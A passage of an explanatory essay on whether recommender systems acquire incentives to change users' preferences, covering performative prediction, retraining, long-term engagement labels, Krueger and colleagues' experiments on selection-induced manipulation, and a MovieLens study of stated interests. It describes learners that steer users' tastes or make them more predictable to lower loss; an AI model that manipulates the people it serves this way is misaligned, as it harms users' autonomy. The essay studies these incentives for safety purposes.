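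Leaving out the history does not solve the problem if the training data come from people who have already seen a lot of outrage. The click rate for outrage averages 0.75 over ten showings, so a model fitted to such data would score every outrage item at 0.75, and the recommender would show outrage from the start. No path in the diagram would run through the user's opinions, yet the recommendations would be the same as if one did. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

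Showing one post to each user would avoid both failures, but it would yield very little data per person. Other feeds will also have already influenced users' tastes. A frozen model also goes out of date as people change for reasons unrelated to the recommender.

### Two ways to be good at prediction

Most platforms retrain their models instead of freezing them, so it matters what repeated retraining optimises. The theory of performative prediction answers this question by including the effect of predictions on people in the objective. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. A survey with the same main title (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a platform that displays a video prominently because a model predicts that a visitor will like it. The visitor is then more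 likely to watch the video, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. A forecast of light traffic has the opposite effect, because it attracts drivers to the road.

Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results when a platform uses the model with parameters $\theta$, and let $z$ be one example from it, such as a user, an item and a response. The performative risk of the model is its expected loss on the data that it helps to produce:

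$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, when each is judged on the data that it would itself produce. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that the current model produces:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big] \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

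The only difference is whether the data change along with the candidate model $\theta$.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same mathematics can describe clicks on political articles. Suppose half the readers are inclined towards politics and half are not. Before the platform uses any model, they click with probabilities 0.62 and 0.38. The model predicts $0.5+\theta$ for inclined readers and $0.5-\theta$ for the others. The platform acts on these predictions, which moves the actual click rates a further $0.25\,\theta$ away from 0.5 in each group. With squared error as the loss, three models compare as follows:

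| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted click rate, inclined readers | Actual click rate, inclined readers | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fitted before first use** | 0.12 | 62% | 65% | 0.2284 |
| **Stable** | 0.16 | 66% | 66% | 0.2244 |
| **Optimal** | 0.24 | 74% | 68% | 0.2212 |

The stable model's predictions are accurate. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups, which moves them further apart. Their clicks then become easier to predict, and this lowers the model's total loss.

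Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into two parts to separate these effects. If $\phi$ is the model now in use, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(\phi)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(\phi)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]}_{\text{steering}}$$

A model can lower the first part (learning) by predicting current users better, but it can lower the second part (steering) only by changing users so that they are easier to predict. In the example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the learning part by 0.0064 and lowers the steering part by 0.0096, so the net gain of 0.0032 comes entirely from changing users.

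### What retraining converges to

Retraining finds the model that best fits the data the current model produced. The stable model is the one that retraining leaves unchanged. In the example, retraining replaces $\theta$ with $0.12 + 0.25\,\theta$. Starting from 0.12, it gives 0.15, 0.1575 and so on towards 0.16. If the platform started with the optimal model, at 0.24, the next rounds would give 0.18, 0.165 and about 0.161. Retraining would undo the steering because the optimal model predicts 74% where the data show 68%.

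Gradient updates on current data behave the same way. The full gradient of the performative risk has one term for how the loss changes with the data held fixed and another for how the data change with the model, but ordinary updates use only the first. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) confirmed that both retraining and repeated gradient descent generally end at a point that is not optimal. The paper's own method has to estimate how the data respond to the model to get closer to the optimum. Someone who wants a predictor to steer users' interests would therefore have to add such an estimate to ordinary training.

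Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if people react mildly enough and the loss function is well behaved. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the data can move per unit of change in the parameters, $b$ the most that the loss gradient can change per unit of change in the data, and $c$ the least curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. Retraining converges if

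$$\varepsilon < \frac{c}{b}$$

and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon b/c$. This factor is 0.25 in the political example, which matches the sequence above.

If the condition fails, retraining can alternate between predictions forever. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. A video that people enjoy only when the platform does not promote it would behave this way. Retraining then predicts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, because no stable prediction exists. The neural networks in large recommenders also violate the curvature assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining will converge on a real platform. But ordinary updates lack the steering term whether or not they converge.

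### When stability and optimality nearly coincide

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most $2L\varepsilon/c$, where $L$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. If predictions barely affect people, $\varepsilon$ is small and the two models are close. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 instead of 0.25, the stable and optimal values in the political example would be about 0.121 and 0.122, so a platform would gain almost nothing from steering.

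Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, put the same idea in terms of a company's influence. They define its performative power as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by choosing a different predictor. For a video platform, this might be a change in how long viewers spend on radical content. Compared with ordinary supervised learning on past data, a company that accounts for its model's effect on people can gain at most an amount proportional to this power. In their model of people who adapt to a classifier, competition reduces the power and personalisation increases it. Recommenders personalise heavily, so we cannot assume that their power is small.

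*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can differ greatly from models that minimise performative risk when predictions have strong effects. The paper treats this as a defect of stable models and develops methods for minimising performative risk directly. That makes sense if the aim is the lowest possible loss. But if the aim is to avoid rewarding a system for changing people, the designer may not want the lowest loss, because part of the reduction may come from changing them.

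### When people's whole history matters

The basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data. But what someone wants to hear this month may depend on years of earlier recommendations. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, allowed for people who adapt slowly and whose present state depends on their past, but they again looked for the model with the lowest performative loss.

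Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study stability in this setting without assuming anything about how people respond. Their example is a music platform where listeners' behaviour depends on every model that has built their playlists. Let $\mathcal{D}_t$ be the data distribution in round $t$, which may depend in any way on all the models used so far. A sequence of models $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ is stable if

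$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_t}\big[\ell(z;\theta_t)\big] \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_t}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big] + o(1)$$

where $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. On average, then, the models do about as well on the data they met as any single fixed model would have done on the same data.

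Farina and Perdomo prove that every no-regret algorithm produces such a sequence if the loss is bounded. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, even when an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the current model. People who react to recommendations can be no worse than such an opponent, so the guarantee covers them. Gradient descent has no regret for convex losses, and neither does retraining on all past data for losses with enough curvature. In the example where retraining on only the latest data made the prediction jump between 0 and 1, retraining on all past data makes it approach one half.

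A similar result holds when several platforms influence the same people. If each platform uses a no-regret algorithm, none could have done better on the data it saw by using a fixed model instead.

Both sides of the inequality use the same data. A model that would have made listeners more predictable gets no credit for it, because the comparison leaves out the data that model would have produced. For the same reason, the result does not limit how far listeners' tastes can move. Farina and Perdomo see the result as explaining why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. By this they mean that the learner has no reason to switch to another fixed model. Listeners could keep changing indefinitely and the sequence would still count as stable.

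### Conditions for the advantage

Whether a supervised recommender has an incentive to change its users depends on three features of how a company trains and uses it.

The predictions must not influence the labels they are scored against. A log of past responses meets this condition because the model being trained did not influence those responses, even though earlier recommendations did.

The recommender also has to choose items by the user's predicted immediate response. If the label were the user's total clicks over the following month, picking the item with the highest prediction would amount to planning a month ahead, even though the training was supervised.

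Finally, nobody should select models by what happens to users after deployment. Hardt and colleagues contrast training on historical data with choosing a model through randomised experiments, which can favour models that steer users. A company might train twenty versions by supervised learning, run each for three months and keep the one with the most clicks. Choosing among versions this way could reward a model for changing users' interests, even though no single training run would.

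Even when all these conditions hold, the recommender can change people. In the political example, retraining led to a stable model with no steering term in its updates, yet the click rate rose from 62% to 66% among inclined readers and fell from 38% to 34% among the others. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on performative prediction, distinguishes shifts in data that a model causes from those with outside causes. Ordinary retraining can't correct the shifts the model causes, because it fits the new behaviour in the same way whether readers click more on politics because of an election or because of the feed.

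Accidents can also have lasting effects. If a one-step recommender happens to show two outrage items, the click rate for outrage rises to 0.6 and overtakes the hobby's 0.5. Once its predictions reflect this, the recommender keeps showing outrage, and the rate climbs to 0.9. A recommender that starts with the hobby keeps showing it too, so both habits are self-confirming. *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, raises a related concern about AI systems that only make predictions. Even if training ignores a prediction's effect on the world, it can still produce a prediction that comes true because of that effect, possibly with bad consequences.

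Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer having no incentive, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. A recommender rewarded for keeping its users' tastes constant could gain by hiding such arguments.

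## How the incentive can return in a supervised system

A recommender can lose the protection described above even when its training is still supervised. It loses that protection if the labels start to count users' later behaviour, if someone chooses among finished models by how their users behave, or if the training data come from people whom earlier recommendations have changed.

### Labels that count later behaviour

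If a regression predicts a user's watch time over the next month from the video currently on screen, picking the video with the highest prediction amounts to planning a month ahead. The choice then also reflects any later viewing caused by changes in the user's tastes.

Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, work this out for podcast recommendations at Spotify, a music and podcast service. Let $\pi^0$ be the recommender now in use, $R_t$ the reward on day $t$ and $T_1$ the day the user leaves for good. The quantity to predict is

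$$Q_{\pi^0}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T_1} R_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\; a_0=a\right]$$

This is the user's total future reward if one slot in the app shows item $a$ today and the current recommender makes every other choice, now and later. It can be estimated from old logs as long as they contain some randomness in what users saw. Choosing the item with the highest $Q_{\pi^0}$ is a policy improvement step in reinforcement learning, even though it looks like a one-step decision. By a standard theorem, the new policy does at least as well as the old one from every state. Repeating the step would in theory lead to the optimal policy.

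In the hobby-and-outrage example, one such step is enough to get as many clicks as the reinforcement learner. Suppose the current recommender picks between the two topics at random, and a model learns to use the next item and the items already shown to predict the number of clicks in the rest of the session. Sessions that open with outrage average 5.75 clicks and sessions that open with the hobby average 5.44, because early outrage raises the click rate for later outrage. A recommender that follows these predictions opens with outrage, keeps showing it and gets 7.5 clicks.

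A recommender that nearly always shows the hobby takes more rounds of retraining to switch to outrage. One outrage item followed by nine hobby items brings 4.9 clicks, compared with 5.0 for ten hobby items, so the next version still opens with the hobby. But in the rare sessions where chance has already produced two outrage items, a third brings 0.6 clicks, compared with 0.5 for a hobby item, so the next version keeps showing outrage. If every version still shows a few items at random, the recommender also does this in sessions with one outrage item after the second round of retraining, and in all sessions after the third.

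Engineers have recommended this kind of conversion because it is convenient. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) points out that a company with a one-step recommender already has logging, a regression model and ranking by score, and can reuse them to rank by predicted long-term engagement. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a setting between 0 and 1 that blends the old ranking with the long-term one, so a company can convert partially.

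Pinterest has put labels of this kind into the rankers for its home feed, related items, search and notifications. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a label that adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation in the same session, discounted at each step. The paper presents this label as a practical substitute for long-horizon reward that avoids the difficulties of reinforcement learning. On the home feed, labels based on downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36%.

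Spotify's system scores a podcast partly by how likely today's listening is to grow into a lasting habit, so it rewards a change in the user by design. Maystre and colleagues found that the shows people were most likely to try were often not the ones they stuck with. In one randomised test, the method raised listening time from recommendations by 81% over 60 days for the users it affected. Because the label is based on minutes, a habit that the listener regrets gets the same score as one they value, though most people would presumably be glad of a podcast they still enjoy two months later.

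### Selecting the learners that change their data

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. A recommender can cause this shift by changing users' interests or by affecting which kinds of users stay. For example, a news site that shows inflammatory articles could drive away its moderate readers, and its predictions might then improve even though nobody had changed their mind.

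Their 2020 experiments tested whether selection among learners can bring out an incentive that ordinary training hides. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every few steps, it overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything those learners have learned, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Researchers call the ordinary training of each learner the inner loop and the selection the outer loop.

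In the prediction task described earlier, a learner can make the first number easier to predict at the next step by predicting the second number less accurately now. Learners trained by gradient descent alone did not learn to do this, but learners in large populations often did when selection was added. A learner whose second prediction happens to exceed 0.5 has a good chance of a low loss when the learners are ranked, and selection then spreads it through the population faster than gradient descent can correct the prediction. A larger population contains more such outliers, and a shorter interval between selections gives them more chances to spread.

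A second test is a game in which a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The reward depends on both moves:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step, so a learner with $\gamma = 0$ should defect. Cooperating corresponds to showing an item that earns less now but changes the user so that later items earn more.

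The learners used reinforcement learning with $\gamma$ set to 0, and without selection they defected as intended. With selection and a large population, they often cooperated, even when selection took place after every step. A longer time horizon in the outer loop therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues identified two causes by testing each separately. To test one, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the sum of rewards over several steps. The learners then cooperated, but not when the sum covered only one step.

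The other cause is correlation, which needs no outer loop. Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ estimates the value of a move by averaging the rewards that have followed it. A learner that mostly repeats its previous move usually scores 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects. Cooperation can then look as good as defection, although defecting would score higher after either previous move. In three of five runs, the learner went on cooperating 80–90% of the time, and in a larger set, 10 of 30 runs failed. All of these runs were set up to start with a recorded memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, the learner always ended up defecting, so the failure is possible but far from typical. A recommender that ignores users' histories could make the same mistake if it mostly shows outrage to people who have already seen a lot of it, because their clicks would make outrage look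 better than it is for a new user.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. It keeps several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step, so any future benefit a learner creates goes to the next learner to arrive. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level without selection, though small populations with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped all of the Q-learning failures.

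### Selection in a simulated news feed

The same paper applies selection to a supervised recommender for news. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Seeing a type of article always raises that user type's interest in it and lowers its other interests. Users who like the top article type become more likely to return.

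Krueger and colleagues trained 20 small neural networks at once to predict each click, each network with its own copy of the user population, and repeated the experiment 20 times. In one condition, the networks only learned from their data. In the other, the researchers also replaced the least accurate fifth of the networks with copies of the most accurate fifth every ten steps.

Selection made the predictions more accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further and sped up the change in who used the service. In both conditions, a single type of user tended to dominate within a few hundred steps. The additional drift in interests under selection is the result relevant to incentives, since both groups of networks had the same loss function and the same rules for users. Drift alone is not evidence of an incentive, because every recommendation causes some under the simulation's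 rules.

More accurate networks might cause more drift just because they are more accurate, so the paper also compares the two conditions at equal accuracy. The selected networks changed their users less than the others did when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners pick up the incentive. Their results held only when the user types began in roughly equal numbers and the mix of users changed faster than users' interests did.

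Context swapping did not help here. As the 20 user populations drifted apart, the best recommendation in one was no longer the best in another, so a network that kept moving between them had trouble learning. Swapping hampered the networks trained without selection and did little to change the drift for networks trained with selection. In the two simpler tests, the right behaviour was the same in every copy, which is seldom true of real audiences.

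### Whether live experiments select in the same way

Companies also choose recommenders by what happens to users after deployment. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, distinguishes four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise something. The ranking formula adds up predictions such as the chance of a click. Companies then use launch experiments, usually lasting one or two weeks, to decide whether a change goes live. Over six to twelve months, teams measure the effect of their work by comparing users who received the changes with users who did not. The company as a whole has goals such as daily active users. So even if a ranker predicts only the next click, the company can still judge changes to it by what users do over months.

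The length of an experiment can determine which version of a ranking system a company keeps. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking for a group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. A company that judged by the first month alone would have dropped the quality terms.

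In a supervised system at Pinterest, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for items that users open and abandon within a second. Results on the home feed improved, but a longer measurement found falling retention among less active users. The team then set a half-second limit for those users, used an automatic search to tune the weights of the ranking formula, and ran another test for a month. The trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both groups. The ranker's training objective had no term for whether people would come back, but the team chose between versions of the ranker based on whether they did.

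At YouTube, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, write the selection down as a second optimisation problem:

$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_{\Phi}\, \mathcal{M}\big(\theta^*(\Phi)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ covers the model's design, training method and reward definition, $\theta^*(\Phi)$ is the resulting model, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of business measures that the company observes only in live tests. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose the changes, train the candidates, pick some for live tests and read the results before proposing more. This raised the number of experiments from between one and ten a week to around a hundred. People supply the initial idea and review the results at the end.

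Other companies are automating parts of the same loop. In *CORAL* (2026), people supervise a system that uses a language model to adjust how a live recommender divides its resources. The system records the measured effect of each adjustment and takes it into account in the next one. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a system that automates the search for models for a search ranker, while people still set the objectives, review the final models and control the live experiments.

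So the outer loop exists, and it often rewards later behaviour. That it also selects recommenders that change what people like is an inference, because neither the Pinterest nor the YouTube team measured preferences. Even if they had, YouTube would not be a clean test of a supervised system, because its underlying ranker also uses reinforcement learning. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that whoever chooses a recommender to deploy implicitly chooses its effects on users' internal states.

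One reason to expect such selection is that users in a live retention test normally stay with the same version throughout. Each version is then judged on users it has influenced, like the networks in the news simulation. Moving users to a different version every day would be equivalent to context swapping, but would make it impossible to measure how any one version affects retention.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect than in the simulation. Population-based training copies learned parameters hundreds of times in a run, while a company compares a limited number of versions and often retrains the winner on new data. Small gains are also hard to detect. The company-wide results in YouTube's tests had margins of error of about 0.02 to 0.05 percentage points, so the tests could not reliably detect a preference shift that added less than that. Maystre and colleagues report that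 even large, lasting changes to recommendations are often hard to distinguish from natural variation in behaviour. However, a shift large enough to detect would count in a version's favour whatever its cause, and a company running a hundred experiments a week has many chances to come across one.

### A preference model fitted to influenced users

A frozen preference model is supposed to remove the incentive even when a recommender plans ahead. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) argues that whether it does depends on where the model comes from. The objection carries some weight because Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, was also first author on the original proposal.

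"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if its customers reacted differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. To test whether a system influences something in a goal-directed way, we can likewise change how its actions affect that thing and see whether its policy changes.

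To apply the test to a diagram, they give every variable a second node, its mechanism, which stands for the rule by which the variable depends on its causes. The original diagram for the frozen model has no path from users' influenced opinions to predicted clicks. But if the company fitted the model to past users' clicks, as is common, the mechanisms form a path of their own:

$$\text{how posts change opinions} \rightarrow \text{how the model predicts clicks} \rightarrow \text{the recommender's policy}$$

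Past users saw posts, changed their opinions and clicked accordingly. If they had reacted differently, the data would have been different, and so would the predictions and the recommendations.

In one invented population, people click on outrage more often as they see more of it, so a frozen model fitted to sessions full of outrage scores it at 0.75, as explained earlier. In another, the click rate for outrage stays at 0.4 however much people see, and the model scores it at 0.4. The hobby scores 0.5 in both, so the recommender shows the hobby to the second population and outrage to the first, whose response to outrage it can change.

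Kenton and colleagues accept that the proposal was probably meant for another kind of model. Data from users who had each seen only one post, for example, would be the same for both populations, and the recommender would choose the hobby for both. They conclude that a causal influence diagram is a reliable guide to incentives only if no mechanism, other than those of the decisions, depends on another. Two systems with the same diagram can differ in this respect.

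However, an ordinary one-step recommender that retrains on its own logs would also meet this test. It would change its recommendations if people reacted to them differently, so it would count as influencing people in a goal-directed way. Kenton and colleagues might accept this, since they include the process that creates a system when they look for adaptation. For example, they count a thermostat as an agent only when its designers are included. But the frozen model in the example above just overestimates the first few outrage items. Unlike a reinforcement learner, it assigns no extra value to an item for raising the click rate of the next one. Better data would correct its overestimate, but would make a reinforcement learner better at exploiting the change.

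### Influence through correlated variables

Critics of the frozen model also object that posts change more than a user's opinions, and that these other changes can carry the same information. This objection would apply even if the designers knew the user's original opinions exactly.

One example is a mobile game that picks opponents for new players and earns money when players buy weapons. A longsword and a more expensive mace are equally good. A beginner who loses to a player with a mace comes to overrate maces and buys one. To stop this, the designers have the system predict purchases as if the beginner's ranking of the weapons had not changed. But the lost match has also taught the beginner how to use a mace. In the data, everyone who knows how to use a mace also overrates it, so the system never observes a player with the new skill and the old ranking.

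Two models then fit the data equally well. In the first model, purchases depend on the ranking, so restoring the old ranking removes the expensive purchase from the predictions, as intended. In the second, purchases depend on the skill, so restoring the ranking doesn't change the predictions, and the system keeps choosing opponents with maces. Similarly, a run of outrage posts in a news feed could both harden a reader's views and make certain commentators familiar. A model that predicts clicks from familiar names would still favour outrage after a designer had reset the views.

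One reply is that a control incentive was only meant to identify what a system benefits from changing, and that influence without such an incentive is a side effect. The critics answer that this understates the problem, because the system can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating people's opinions on purpose. A user would find it hard to tell this side effect from deliberate manipulation.

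A more constructive reply is to add the correlation to the diagram and freeze the second variable as well, so that the system predicts purchases from the player's original skill and original ranking. The designers can repeat this for every channel they discover. However, each frozen variable makes the system less able to predict what people will buy or click on, and the approach covers only the channels the designers have thought of. It also requires separating a user's original state from the influenced one, which is difficult when a model pools clicks from many people who have all used the service for years.

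## What people's stated interests tell a recommender

A one-step recommender that learns from a fixed log has no incentive to change its users, whether the log records clicks or survey answers. The choice between clicks and survey answers as training labels therefore has to depend on other factors, most importantly how well each predicts what people will be glad to have seen.

### The case for watching what people do

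Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that economists often give more weight to what people choose than to what they say, because survey answers may not predict behaviour. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, review psychological evidence that people are poor judges of what they will enjoy. People misjudge how their liking for something will change with repetition, and they overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. In a 2009 study, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found that people predicted their enjoyment of an event better if they knew only how another person had reacted to it than if they knew about the event itself. Many recommenders also predict one person's response from the responses of people with similar records.

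Behaviour is also far more plentiful than survey replies, as the figures from Kuaishou showed.

### Clicks that end in disappointment

People click before they have seen the item, so a click mostly measures the appeal of the title and the cover picture. *Clicks can be Cheating* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) measured how often clicks were satisfying in a public data set of 1.5 million clicks on TikTok. It counted a click as satisfying if the user then gave a thumbs-up, saved the video as a favourite or watched it to the end. Only 39% of clicks met this standard, and for more than 60% of the videos, fewer than half of the clicks did. In data from a news site, where a satisfying click meant more than 30 seconds on the article, the share was 69%.

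These figures may overstate the disappointment, since someone can enjoy half a video and move on. But a model trained on clicks treats a disappointing click the same as a satisfying one. It learns that attractive covers bring clicks, so it recommends more items with attractive covers, which then get more clicks.

Training only on the satisfying clicks, an obvious remedy, lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 12% on the TikTok data, even though the test counted only satisfying clicks. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to having too few training examples left.

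Their own method keeps every click and tries to remove the effect of the cover afterwards. One part of the model gives the whole item a score $a$, and another gives its title and cover a score $b$ between 0 and 1. The two parts learn to predict clicks from the product $ab$. When the system ranks items, it subtracts the score that an average item with the same title and cover would get. If $c$ is the user's average value of $a$ over all items, the final score is

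$$ab - cb = (a-c)\,b$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.4, a dull video with a lurid cover has $a = 0.45$ and $b = 0.9$, and a good video with a plain cover has $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.5$. The dull video ranks higher on predicted clicks, by 0.405 to 0.35, but the good video ranks higher after the subtraction, by 0.15 to 0.045. The method improved ranking quality by 11% on the TikTok data and by 7% on the news data, so part of the gap between clicks and satisfaction can be closed without asking users any questions.

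People can also regret clicking on something that was exactly what they expected. Someone may enjoy celebrity gossip and still wish they spent less time on it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes this as a conflict between a preference and a meta-preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences. Clicks don't reveal this conflict, but a survey can, though only if it asks the right question. The same person may answer "How much would you enjoy this?" and "Do you want to see more of this?" differently about the same item.

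### Guesses about unseen films

Chen and colleagues tested the enjoyment question with data from MovieLens, a non-commercial website run by a research group at the University of Minnesota. Members rate films from half a star to five stars and receive predictions of how they would rate others. The site does not stream films. From March 2023 to May 2024, members were asked on the homepage whether they had seen a particular film and, if not, how they thought they would rate it.

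The site displayed this prompt 3.0 million times, and members left 98.8% of them unanswered. The answers included 26,020 separate guesses about films that members said they had not seen. For 551 of these guesses, made by 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later, with a median gap of 58 days. Chen and colleagues excluded faster ratings because most came within half an hour of the guess, too soon for anyone to have watched a film.

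They compared the guesses with four machine predictions. The first was the one MovieLens made at the time. For the next two, they trained models on up to 33 million ratings and updated them with everything each member had rated before making the guess. The first of these models, matrix factorisation, describes each member and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The second, a neighbourhood model, predicts from the member's ratings of the 20 most similar films. The fourth prediction came from a model that combines the other three with facts such as the film's age and genre, and learns from other members' later ratings.

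| Prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member's own guess** | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| **Combined model** | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| **Neighbourhood model** | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| **Matrix factorisation** | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| **MovieLens's prediction** | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

A correlation of 1 means that the prediction and the rating rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. The members' guesses were clearly more accurate than every machine prediction by the first two measures. Adding the guesses to the combined model cut its mean squared error by 26%, but adding the machine predictions to the guesses brought no clear improvement.

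To explain what the members know, Chen and colleagues divide the later rating $y_{im}$ of film $m$ by member $i$ into four parts:

$$y_{im} = q_m + \mu_i + \tau_{im} + \varepsilon_{im}$$

Here $q_m$ is the film's general appeal, $\mu_i$ is how generously the member rates, $\tau_{im}$ is the match between this member and this film, and $\varepsilon_{im}$ is chance, such as the member's mood that evening. A recommender with millions of ratings can estimate the first two parts well, but it can learn about the match only from tastes that already show in the member's ratings. The member may know more, for example from having seen the trailer or from loving a director whose films they never rated. After Chen and colleagues used average ratings to remove the first two parts, the guess had a correlation of 0.63 with what remained, compared with 0.47 for the best machine prediction.

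The last column of the table matters most for a recommender, which has to choose between films for one person. It covers the 77 members who later gave different ratings to at least two films. Their guesses ordered the films better than MovieLens did, but their lead of 5 to 8 percentage points over the trained models is within the margin of error. When at least 90 days passed between the guess and the rating, the two models trained on ratings alone did better than the members, though this comparison includes only 27 people.

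The sample of films partly explains the poor result for MovieLens. In four-fifths of the 551 cases, the film was among the hundred that MovieLens ranked highest for the member. Its predictions for such films are all high and close together, so they vary too little to track the later ratings closely. On a broader sample of films, its correlation was 0.54, still below the members' 0.84.

Members also guessed their ratings for 238 films that they said they had not seen but had in fact rated, typically about four years earlier. The guesses could not have influenced those old ratings, yet had a correlation of 0.67 with them. So the guesses contain information about taste, and are accurate not only because people stick to what they said. Matrix factorisation and the neighbourhood model predicted the old ratings slightly better, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.73. But these were mostly old, popular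 films, and the members had rated a great many others, so the models had plenty of data.

The study used standard models and did not test newer recommenders built on language models or on the order of a user's actions. Its models also learned from ratings, which are stated opinions too, so the study compares what people say before watching a film with what they and others have said after watching films. It does not directly compare stated interest with clicks or watch time.

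### The films that people never try

The 551 cases are 2% of the guesses, and the sample is biased because people mostly watch what they expect to like. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they had guessed they would give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had guessed they would give one star. If somebody wrongly expects to hate documentaries, they will probably never watch one, and the mistake will not appear in the data.

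Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to cases that resembled the unrated guesses. For example, if few people rate a film after guessing two stars, each such case counts for more. With these weights, and leaving out obscure films, the members' correlation rose to 0.75, compared with 0.53 and 0.54 for the two models trained on ratings. The correction assumes that people with the same guess, certainty and rating history are equally likely to record a rating whether or not they would like the film. That may be false, because a member who guesses two stars and watches the film anyway may have had a good reason, such as a friend's recommendation.

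The people who answer are also unusual. Only about one in seven members who saw the prompt ever gave a guess, and MovieLens attracts enthusiasts who have rated hundreds of films. They may know their own taste better than most people do.

This selection matters more for a recommender that relies on stated interest than for the accuracy figures. Such a recommender would show people what they expect to like and hold back the rest, so it would rarely collect the ratings that could show when their guesses were too pessimistic.

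### Predicting the answers instead of asking

No platform can ask each user about every item in its catalogue, so a supervised recommender has to learn from the answers it gets and predict the rest. Much of the members' advantage seems to disappear at this step.

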